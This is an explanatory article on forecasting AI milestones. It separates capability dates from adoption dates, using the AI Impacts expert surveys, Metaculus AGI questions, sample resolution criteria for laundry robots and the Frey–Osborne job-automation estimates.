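# Forecasting AI milestones that depend on technology, robots and social acceptance: capability timelines and adoption timelines

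## Capability, deployment and adoption: what each forecast claims

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually attach a date to a milestone, such as a machine passing an exam, driving a taxi or folding clothes. Researchers, economists, forecasting platforms and companies publish these forecasts, and governments, colleges and employers use them to plan. Many milestones that matter for work depend on more than software. Someone has to build the robot, sell it at a price people will pay, meet legal requirements and persuade customers to accept it, and each of these steps has its own date.

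Take the prediction "robots will do the laundry by 2035". A person who makes it could have any of these events in mind:

- A robot in a laboratory folds a basket of mixed washing without help.
- A company puts a laundry robot on sale, and its first buyers use it every week.
- The robot handles a load for less than the household would otherwise spend, in money or in its own time.
- Safety rules permit the machine, and people trust it alone in the house with a toddler.
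- Half of homes have one.

The same person could consistently give the laboratory success a 95% chance by 2035 and adoption by half of homes a 3% chance (both figures are invented). Two people could also argue about the prediction when they disagree only about which event it refers to. To avoid that, forecasters write down resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened, before they argue about the year.

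### From capability to widespread use

A capability forecast predicts when a machine will be able to do a stated task to a stated standard, whoever uses it. An adoption forecast predicts when a stated share of people or firms will use the machine, or when it will be used in a stated share of work hours. A machine usually moves from capability to demonstration, then to deployment, profitable use and widespread use.

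Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, including folding laundry. In autumn 2023, a larger survey in the same series, now run by the research group AI Impacts, reached 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that laundry folding would be feasible within ten years (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The robot has to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to. The criterion does not cover use in homes, price or demand. Strictly, the milestone could be met before anyone builds such a robot, because a laboratory only has to be able to build one.

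A demonstration is a first public success at a task under conditions the developer chooses. In a towel-folding demonstration, the developer picks the towels, the table and the take that goes online, so the demonstration can come before the capability that viewers infer from it. Folding one neat stack does not show that a robot can match a shop employee's speed and quality over a working day. Developers can also skip the demonstration, since a software firm may release a feature to its customers without showing it publicly first.

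Deployment means regular service for real users, at any scale. Ten robots folding sheets in one hotel would count. Software can now move from capability to deployment very quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University accept that developers can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once. They deny that this is diffusion, economists' term for the spread of actual use. Robot makers cannot reach new users that quickly, because each additional user needs another machine.

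Use becomes profitable when the machine costs less than the alternative, usually a person's labour. Deployment often comes earlier, because a developer may run a service at a loss to learn from it. Widespread use does not strictly need profit either, since a household may buy a robot that saves it no money just to avoid folding laundry. Permission and trust determine whether a company may deploy at all, and they matter again when it has to win over cautious buyers as well as enthusiasts.

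Widespread use needs a measure before it can have a date. In August 2024, according to figures that *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, takes from the work of Narayanan and Kapoor, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Somebody who had predicted that a third of the country would be "using AI" by then would have been right by the count of heads and badly wrong by the count of hours. The same gap between touching a tool and relying on it shows up among companies. In a survey that the consultancy McKinsey (2026) ran in May and June 2026, nearly nine in ten of 1,719 respondents said that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter reported redesigning their workflows around it. (McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and these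 are respondents' own accounts.)

The adoption lag is the time between a capability and a stated level of use, and forecasters can estimate it only if they specify both. For example, they could estimate the time from the first robot that matches a shop employee at folding to robots in half of homes. "The lag for laundry robots" is too vague to estimate because it specifies neither point.

According to Second Thoughts, later stages depend on progress in earlier ones, but the earlier ones also need feedback that only later ones supply. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Waymo's self-driving cars took some twenty years of development, much of it field trials, because roads produce situations that no one thought to simulate. Laundry seems to need field trials too. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts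 on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, says that without a machine that learns as people do, developers have to go into "a thousand different homes" to teach robots to pick up dishes or fold clothes. If so, the date at which a robot can fold clothes in any home depends partly on how soon robots get into homes, and a forecaster cannot settle the capability date first and add deployment and adoption afterwards.

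McKinsey notes that rapid adoption may also slow or reverse if a product fails, causes harm or takes too long to raise productivity.

Each part of the path has its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path slightly differently, into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and pair each with a measure. Benchmarks (standard tests) show what methods can do. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a tool, show whether a product helps. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track how whole organisations adapt. It is hard to predict from a benchmark score how many homes will own a robot, or to judge from a survey of homes what the best robot can do.

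### What a forecast date contains

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years rather than naming a single one. If T is the unknown year in which the milestone happens, F(t) is the probability that it has happened by year t. F starts near zero and never falls. The median is the year at which F reaches 50%. A forecaster whose median for the laundry robot is 2035 thinks the milestone is as likely to come after 2035, or never, as it is to come by then.

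Surveys ask forecasters for a few points on a probability curve, since nobody can report a whole curve from memory. Grace and colleagues asked each participant for three. Half of the participants named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance; the other half gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Quoting only 2047 leaves out both the twenty-year gap between those dates and the 50% chance that HLMI comes after 2047.

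Averaging forecasts also hides disagreement between forecasters. If one forecaster is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2070, the average curve stays at 50% for the forty years in between, a probability neither of them would give. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the band that contains the middle half of individual curves, so that readers can see how much the experts disagree as well as how unsure they are on average.

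Fitting a gamma curve also assumes that the milestone will eventually happen, because the curve approaches 100% over time. That may be reasonable for folding a shirt, but it is much less reasonable for robots in half of homes, which might never happen if laundries get cheap or people dislike the machines. A curve used to forecast adoption should be able to level off below 100%.

Half of homes cannot use a competent laundry robot until one exists, so the probability of reaching the adoption milestone by any given year can be no higher than the probability of reaching the capability milestone by that year. Anyone who gives adoption the higher probability has changed the meaning of "laundry robot" between the two questions. This rule does not determine how large the gap between the two forecasts should be.

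A conditional forecast assumes that some other stated event happens. "If a robot that folds as well as a shop employee goes on sale for the price of a washing machine by 2030, half of homes will have one by 2040" forecasts only adoption. It can be a good forecast even if no such robot appears, though nobody will then be able to test it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses this form for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. Assuming that AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. To get the experts' overall estimate of the danger from these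 figures, one also needs the probability of each kind of progress.

People quoting a forecast can easily leave out its conditions. The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so the year 2047 is, strictly speaking, also conditional.

The last distinction is between a task and an occupation. A task is a piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as folding a shirt. An occupation is what an employer pays a person to do, which in a laundry may include sorting, treating stains, clearing a jammed dryer and handling complaints. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for FAOL was 2116, about seventy years after the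 median for HLMI, although one would expect similar dates because a machine that can do every task should need to learn little more to do every occupation.

The researchers do not know why. One possibility they suggest is that some participants answered the occupation question as though it asked when employers would actually replace people, although the wording told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". If so, even specialists with the definition in front of them forecast adoption instead of capability, and a single published number can unintentionally mix the two.

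### Two opposite errors

Readers can misread a capability forecast by assuming that AI will be used as soon as it is capable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, said that within five years such systems would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". His career advice follows from his capability forecast only if hospitals would hand over the work soon after the systems became good enough. Narayanan compares the remark with projections that radiology will grow for decades, and adds that this growth does not seem to depend on any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI. If Narayanan is right, the training advice would have been wrong even if Hinton was right about the capability.

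The opposite error is to treat slow adoption as proof that the capability is missing. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Much of this low usage came from people who never picked the better model themselves. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 with a switcher that chooses the model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

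Patel has argued more carefully than most that slow adoption of AI is evidence of missing capabilities. In June 2025, on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast, he rejected the idea that large companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because their management was stodgy. That December he called talk of slow diffusion "cope" and said that the models of the time "just lack the capabilities" for broad economic value. He reasons that firms routinely hire skilled people they don't know and quickly get useful work from them. A machine with all the abilities of such a person would be easier to bring in, since it could read a company's files in minutes and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. He concludes that if companies are not buying such machines by the million, the machines must not exist.

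For a machine that can do an entire office job, including the part where a newcomer works out how the place runs, this is a good argument. It gets weaker as the capability gets narrower. A robot that folds perfectly cannot lower its own price, certify itself as safe or move the furniture to make room. The general point is one of conditional probability: what matters is how likely low use would be if the capability existed, compared with how likely it would be if it did not. Suppose that a good laundry robot, at its first price, would have a 95% chance of being rare after two years, while a bad one would be rare for certain. Finding few robots in homes then says almost nothing about whether they can fold. Suppose instead that the product is free, legal and already on everyone's phone, and that a good version would have only a 20% chance of being ignored. Now low use counts heavily against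 it, by a factor of five. (The percentages are invented; the arithmetic is Bayes' rule.)

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI must reach certain capability thresholds to affect the world, but that reaching them is not always enough. They expect the effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing fast. By their own account, then, neither a disappointing model release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

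### Which date a decision needs

A training agency deciding whether to open a two-year course for laundry workers needs an adoption forecast, which estimates when machines will take over a stated share of the work hours in the laundries that hire its graduates. If a robot sets a folding record in a laboratory, the agency has reason to revisit the forecast next year. The owner of one of those laundries needs to know when a robot will cost less per load than the staff do, which may happen well before most competitors have bought one. A safety regulator has to be ready by the first deployment, however small.

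Someone worried about a single misuse needs the capability date, because one attacker with a working tool is enough, and that attacker can act before the tool is profitable, lawful or popular. Cyberattacks show how fast capability can advance. McKinsey cites an April 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, could carry out multi-step attacks on test networks without human help, work that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models in the institute's evaluations could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The wording of a capability forecast matters because a leading laboratory could have the capability before a criminal with a laptop does, and defenders have the time between those two dates to prepare.

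## How the wording of a milestone changes the forecast

The AI Impacts surveys ask about human-level machines in two ways, once for tasks and once for occupations, and the answers are decades apart. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted on a jury, and add: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to occupations and repeats these instructions almost word for word. FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it at higher quality and lower cost than human workers. The researchers rephrase this as the point when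 "machines could be built" to do so for any occupation.

The survey's 39 single tasks, such as folding laundry, only have to be "feasible" as described earlier, meaning within a year's work for a leading laboratory, regardless of price. If a robot matched a shop employee at folding laundry but cost ten times the employee's wage, the task would be feasible, but HLMI would not be reached until folding got cheaper. HLMI is therefore a capability milestone with a cost condition. The definition doesn't specify whether the cost includes developing or insuring the machine, so respondents had to guess.

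The jury exclusion is harder to apply to jobs such as nursing. Most people would agree that a juror has to be human, and many hospital patients may prefer a human nurse too. Respondents who consider that preference an intrinsic advantage will leave much of nursing out of their forecast, while those who consider it a passing taste will include the time until there is a robot that patients like.

In all four waves of the survey, respondents expected FAOL more than half a century later than HLMI, although the definitions, read literally, give no reason to expect it later. They may even give a slight reason to expect it sooner, because HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish" every task, which presumably means the machines exist, while FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for every occupation.

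### Four waves of answers

Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each time, her team wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. In 2022, 738 researchers from two conferences took part. In 2023, the team included six venues, offered $50 for a reply and heard from 2,778 people, 15% of those it reached. Researchers from the added venues answered much like the rest.

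In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question. The questions were assigned at random, so the gap between the forecasts cannot come from having asked a more pessimistic group about FAOL.

The newest survey wave went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The table lists the years in which the average curve reaches 50%.

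| Survey year | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. The researchers first published that figure, and small changes to their code later moved it by a year.)

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Someone who followed only one question would have concluded either that expert opinion had hardly changed (HLMI) or that experts had become much more doubtful (FAOL). Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, in the latest wave by five years for HLMI and 18 for FAOL.

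The 2024 figures were 21 months old when they came out, so they do not reflect AI progress in 2025 and 2026. Portfolio.hu also reports that the researchers think the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues.

### Why occupations get later dates

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, took the two dates at face value and asked whether respondents really expect humanity to have machines that are better at everything and "effectively sit on that for several generations". Possibly none of them do, since different people answered the two questions and no one had to reconcile the dates. But the groups were random, so the same person would probably have given very different answers depending on which question they got, and that still needs explaining. Grace and colleagues mention several possible explanations without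 settling on one, and their data allow a partial check of each.

Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" and of work at a screen when they read "task". Grace and colleagues suggest this from their experience of trying out questions on people, but they did not test it in the survey. Two results count against it. Before the FAOL question, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They most often named occupations in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the natural and social sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment, sport and media (39). People thinking of manual work would presumably have named more builders and cleaners. Respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house sooner (in 17 years) than prove publishable theorems (in 22). Physical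 work may still explain part of the gap, since nurses and laboratory scientists do plenty of it.

The researchers also suspect that some respondents allowed time for adoption when answering the occupation question, despite the instruction. The spread of the answers is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In an analysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski found that the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 implied by each person's curve formed two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. He found no such split for HLMI. If everyone had added ten or twenty years for adoption, all the answers would have moved later without splitting. The two clusters could mean that people were answering different questions, for example whether machines could do every job and whether society would ever let them. They could equally come from disagreement about how hard the hardest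 job is. To distinguish these explanations, a survey would have to ask another random group when employers will have replaced people in every occupation. If those dates matched the FAOL dates, respondents probably did include adoption in their FAOL answers.

The order of the questions may matter more. The FAOL group first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, then named a job likely to be among the last and estimated a date for it. By then they had nearly answered the FAOL question, because full automation cannot come before the last job is automated. The HLMI group did no such exercise, and someone who is asked about "every task" may picture typical tasks and forget the difficult ones. This explanation is attractive because it does not assume that anyone misread the definition. It would also be easy to test, by having half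 of the HLMI group name and date the hardest task first, and by asking half of the FAOL group about FAOL without the earlier questions.

The remaining candidate is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Anyone who fears a great war or a collapse in research should then give a later date for FAOL. A rough calculation limits how much this can explain. Suppose that the two milestones are really the same event and that a major disruption, if one comes, prevents it. If d(t) is the chance of a disruption by year t, then

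P(FAOL by t) = (1 − d(t)) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption).

In Adamczewski's table of the averaged curves, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when HLMI is slightly above 50%. So 1 − d(2051) is at most 0.4, and respondents would on average have to put the chance of a disruption by 2051 at 60% or more. In 2110 the two curves are at 50% and 80%, which gives d(2110) = 1 − 0.5/0.8, or about 38%. (His recalculation puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly before the published 2116.) But the chance that a disruption has happened by a given year cannot fall over time. The explanation could still hold if science often recovers from disruptions, but respondents would still have to think a major disruption by mid-century more likely than not. The assumption may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

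### Asking for a year or for a probability

The dates also depend on the form of the answer, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among participants who named years for set probabilities, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for set years.

In the raw replies, people gave earlier forecasts when asked for a time than when asked for a probability. The median participant expected it to take 20 years until HLMI had an even chance. But when the question asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only for the 40-year horizon. The same thing happened with single jobs. About 85% of people asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to replace a retail salesperson named 2043 or an earlier year, while half of those asked directly for the chance by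 2043 gave 50% or less.

Grace and colleagues also found this effect in 2016 and 2022. They do not know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The headline year of 2047 therefore falls between roughly 2040 and roughly 2057, and a survey that used only one form would have reported one of those years instead. In the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the combined HLMI date moved by 13 years, less than the 17 years between the two forms of the question. A reader should check that two surveys asked the question in the same way before concluding that experts have changed their minds.

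### Putting tasks and occupations into one date

Adamczewski thinks AI Impacts should stop publishing two headline dates. He regards HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question, and argues that printing both results in practice lets writers pick the one they prefer. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 results, he found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

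His alternative gives the two sets of answers equal weight and takes the median of the individual curves in each year, whereas Grace and colleagues take the mean. The pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

The choice of median or mean matters most in the tail. With the mean, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the people who think full automation nearly impossible hold the average down for centuries. The median is largely unaffected by how extreme their forecasts are. Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and only moderate confidence in pooling.

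Pooling stops selective quotation, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If some respondents dated adoption when they answered the FAOL question, then 2073 mixes capability dates with adoption dates, and nobody could say what would have to happen in 2073 for the forecast to come true. Adamczewski replies that the original researchers already merge answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. That comparison is not quite fair, because those two groups were answering about one event with one definition, but it is still unclear whether the HLMI and FAOL groups had the same event in mind. Until someone finds out, it seems safer to quote both dates with their definitions.

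### How later reports misread the questions

Later reports can also misdescribe what a survey question asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of AI forecasting from the research organisation RAND. Its summary describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". However, the question excludes economic deployment. Respondents were asked when machines "could be built" and were told to consider feasibility.

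The slip matters because of what a reader would infer from it. If HLMI were about capability and FAOL about deployment, the 69 years between them would be the experts' estimate of an adoption lag, from machines that can do everything to machines that have taken over every job. A government could then conclude that AI researchers expect society to have seven decades to adapt. They made no such forecast. (If some respondents did ignore the instruction, RAND's description may by accident fit what those people had in mind, but it would still be wrong about the question.)

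The mistake is striking because the same report carefully distinguishes the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of its effects on society. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They also disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that human reviewers had to correct drafts which "conflated distinct concepts". Readers cannot tell whether a model or a person wrote the sentence about FAOL.

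RAND's report uses the acronym HLMI in two senses. The summary gives it the AI Impacts meaning, machines that outperform people at every task. The chapter on definitions instead describes machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the chapter on methods attaches that wording to the AI Impacts result. The wording comes from an older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It sets a much lower bar, because machines need only match a typical human in most professions, rather than beat people at every task on both quality and price. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040–2050 for an even chance of HLMI. AI Impacts got 2061 in 2016, but much of the difference may come from its higher bar rather than from experts losing confidence.

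The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a similar mistake in how it reported results from its expert panel, LEAP. It had asked each expert what share of the panel would say that the world in 2030 most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then restored the original wording after critics objected, according to a note in *Introducing LEAP*. The share and the chance can differ widely. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario and 77% a slower one would answer 23%, but would give rapid progress no chance of being the majority's verdict.

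### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy, ties its milestones to specific tests. Forecasters predict the date of the first "weakly general" AI system in one question and the first "general" one in another. For either milestone, a single integrated system must meet four criteria, and someone must have tested it and announced the result.

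| What the system has to do | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | Pass for human in a typed Turing test of the Loebner Silver Prize kind | Pass for human in a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it |
| Show understanding or knowledge | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each |
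| Solve problems | Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Act | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using a robot body |

Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) gave a median of August 2028 for the weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the general one, from about 1,900. Both dates are for a demonstration, so a forecaster who believes that existing models could already meet all four criteria for the weakly general system still has to predict when somebody will test one model on all of them, including a type of Turing test whose prize contest last took place in 2019. The date could slip for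 years because nobody runs the tests.

Building the model car is the only task in either list that software cannot do alone. It requires a robot that can see, pick up and assemble small parts, so the general question depends on progress in robotics as well as in language models. Because one system must meet every criterion, the date can be no earlier than the date for the slowest one. Someone who uses the forecast to plan for office work may therefore be reading a date that depends on when a robot can build a model car. The conversation test is also much harder in the second question, so the gap of about four years between the two medians does not measure how far robots lag behind.

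The assembly criterion depends less on workplace conditions than one might expect, because a single success is enough. The robot can be slow and extremely expensive, and no one has to sell it or put it to work. A robot that builds one model car in a laboratory might be useless on an assembly line, where it would have to do the same thing all day at a competitive cost.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They think such questions tend to produce earlier dates than surveys do, because a platform needs verifiable criteria, which narrow the target. The ten-year gap between Metaculus's 2032 and the 2042 that AI researchers gave for HLMI may therefore overstate how much the two groups disagree. A system could pass the four tests in the Metaculus question long before machines do every task more cheaply than people,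 and the researchers answered two years earlier, in 2024 rather than 2026.

### Writing resolution criteria

Metaculus's criteria are easier to check than the AI Impacts definitions, and further from what most people want to know. No outsider can establish that a laboratory could build a laundry robot within a year if it wanted to. An outsider can watch a robot do the washing. The practical answer is usually to ask about a demonstration that is demanding enough to stand in for the capability, and to ask about use separately. Take the prediction that robots will do the laundry by 2035. As a capability question it could read: *Before 1 January 2036, will a robot do household laundry as well as an experienced laundry worker in an independent test?*

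- The testers have no financial tie to the developer. They collect fifty mixed loads from ten homes that the developer has never visited.
- The robot sorts, washes, dries and folds every load. Nobody touches the washing or steers the robot, either on the spot or from a distance.
- Three laundry managers judge the results without knowing who did which load. The robot passes if they rate its work at least as highly as that of a worker with a year's experience, and if it damages no more items and takes no longer.
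- One pass is enough. The robot's price and legal status do not matter, nor does it have to be on sale.
- If nobody has run such a test by the deadline, the question is void.

As an adoption question it could read: *In 2035, will robots do most of the laundry in at least half of American households?*

- The answer comes from a survey of at least 5,000 households, chosen to represent the country, which a statistical agency or a university runs during the year.
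- A household counts if, in the previous four weeks, a robot took more than half of its loads from the laundry basket to the folded pile inside the home. A rented robot counts, and one that sits unused in a cupboard does not.
- Loads that the household sends out do not count, however automated the laundry that handles them.
- Loads for which a remote worker steered the robot do not count.
- If no such survey exists, the answer is no, since a robot in half of all homes would hardly escape the statisticians.

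The two questions are designed to treat missing evidence differently. If nobody has tested a robot, its ability remains unknown, and resolving the question as "no" would penalize forecasters who were right about the technology but wrong about people's interest in testing it. Voiding the question avoids this, but makes the forecast conditional on a test taking place. Developers who expect to fail will stay away, so forecasters should expect the tested robots to be the better ones. A large prize for the first pass would help by giving developers a reason to enter as soon as they have a chance of passing.

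Small changes to these rules could move the dates by years. If remote steering counted, a dexterous robot with poor judgement could pass the capability test because a person would make the decisions. If laundry sent out counted, half of all households might qualify by using cheap automated laundries, even if they had no robots at home.

It helps to test a draft question before anyone forecasts on it. AI Impacts tested its new survey questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. The writer of a forecasting question can similarly ask readers to judge invented outcomes. Suppose one robot in the basement does the washing for a whole block of flats. Some readers will say this happens "inside the home" and others will disagree, so the question needs a rule about shared robots before the first forecast.

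## Judging from tasks whether a job can be automated

Researchers can test machines only on tasks, not whole jobs. To forecast what will happen to bookkeepers or truck drivers, they usually break the occupation into tasks, judge how much of each a machine could do, and combine those judgments. Most published figures for "jobs at risk" come from some version of this procedure. At best it gives a capability forecast, and combining the judgments can introduce many errors.

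### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Maike Osborne of Oxford University made the best-known estimate, that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. They took their descriptions of occupations from O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. They matched these descriptions with employment statistics for 2010, which left them with 702 occupations and about 138 million jobs.

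They began with 70 occupations they felt sure about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each occupation's description and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could perform the tasks, given enough data. They labeled an occupation 1 if they considered all its tasks automatable, and 0 otherwise.

To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, they needed something measurable that separates the ones from the zeros. They expected three bottlenecks to hold automation back, and chose nine O\*NET scores to represent them:

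- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job requires working in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: noticing how others react, negotiating, persuading, and caring for people.

Most of the scores measure how much of an ability the job needs. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly requires a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery requires a high level.

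A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones, then did the extending. It learned a function f of the nine scores from the 70 labelled occupations and converted it into a probability:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 2 gives about 88%. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process for f, which allows the function to be nonlinear, so originality can matter a lot in one kind of job and hardly at all in another.

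They tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. It scored almost 0.9, which means that, given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked them correctly about nine times in ten. Guessing would score 0.5. So the labels follow a pattern in the nine scores, but the labels could still be wrong. No test could check that in 2013, because nobody had a list of occupations that machines had taken over.

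Finally, they called a probability above 0.7 high risk and one below 0.3 low risk. That put 47% of employment in the high group, 19% in the middle and 33% in the low group. So the 47% is the share of 2010 US employment in occupations whose scores resemble those of occupations that a group of researchers had judged fully automatable.

### How 47% became a forecast of job losses

The labelling question contained no date. Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and said they had left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. So the 47% is a capability forecast with a vague date.

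The paper itself, though, describes the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and predicts that computers will replace most workers in transport and logistics in a first wave. The method doesn't support a timeline. A probability of 0.95 rather than 0.75 means that an occupation looks more like the ones with label 1. Even if a job looks very much like them, it could still take decades for someone to build the machine that can do it.

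Summaries of the result then dropped the caveats. The abstract on Oxford's website, the only part many people will have read, says Frey and Osborne estimate that about 47% of US employment "is at risk", without mentioning what they left out. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, restates the result as 47% at risk "in the next two decades", which omits both the "unspecified" and the "perhaps". His abstract opens with the fear of high unemployment, then cites studies that put around half of all jobs at risk. A reader could easily conclude that half of all jobs will be gone by 2033, which none of these sources estimated.

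### Checking the labels and the unit

Early in 2017, Walsh asked many more people to label the same 70 occupations. He surveyed 101 robotics experts, 200 AI researchers, and several hundred readers of The Conversation, a news site for academic writing. The original group had labelled 37 of the occupations as automatable. The robotics experts labelled an average of 29.0 as automatable, the AI researchers 31.1 and the readers 36.5.

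The specialists were thus more cautious than both the public and the Oxford group, although not by much, since 31 of 70 occupations is still 44%. The readers had found the survey through an article that described Frey and Osborne's work, which may have moved their answers closer to its results. Individual experts also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about ten occupations in each group, even though the original labellers had considered all 70 cases clear. Walsh did not recalculate the 47% with his experts' labels.

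In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to rating whole occupations, because people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day while another spends half the week explaining accounts to clients. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities relate to the tasks that individual workers report in an international survey of adult skills, then calculated a risk for each worker. With the same 70% threshold, they found that 9% of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

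The drop from 47% to 9% comes from letting tasks vary within an occupation. It involved no new judgement about what machines can do, since both studies rest on the same 70 labels. The lower figure isn't obviously better. A clerk who reports talking to customers has a job that looks hard to automate, but the employer may be able to reorganise the work so that nobody needs to. Frey and Osborne give examples of such redesign. Builders can prefabricate parts of a house in a factory, where conditions don't vary, and Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could navigate.

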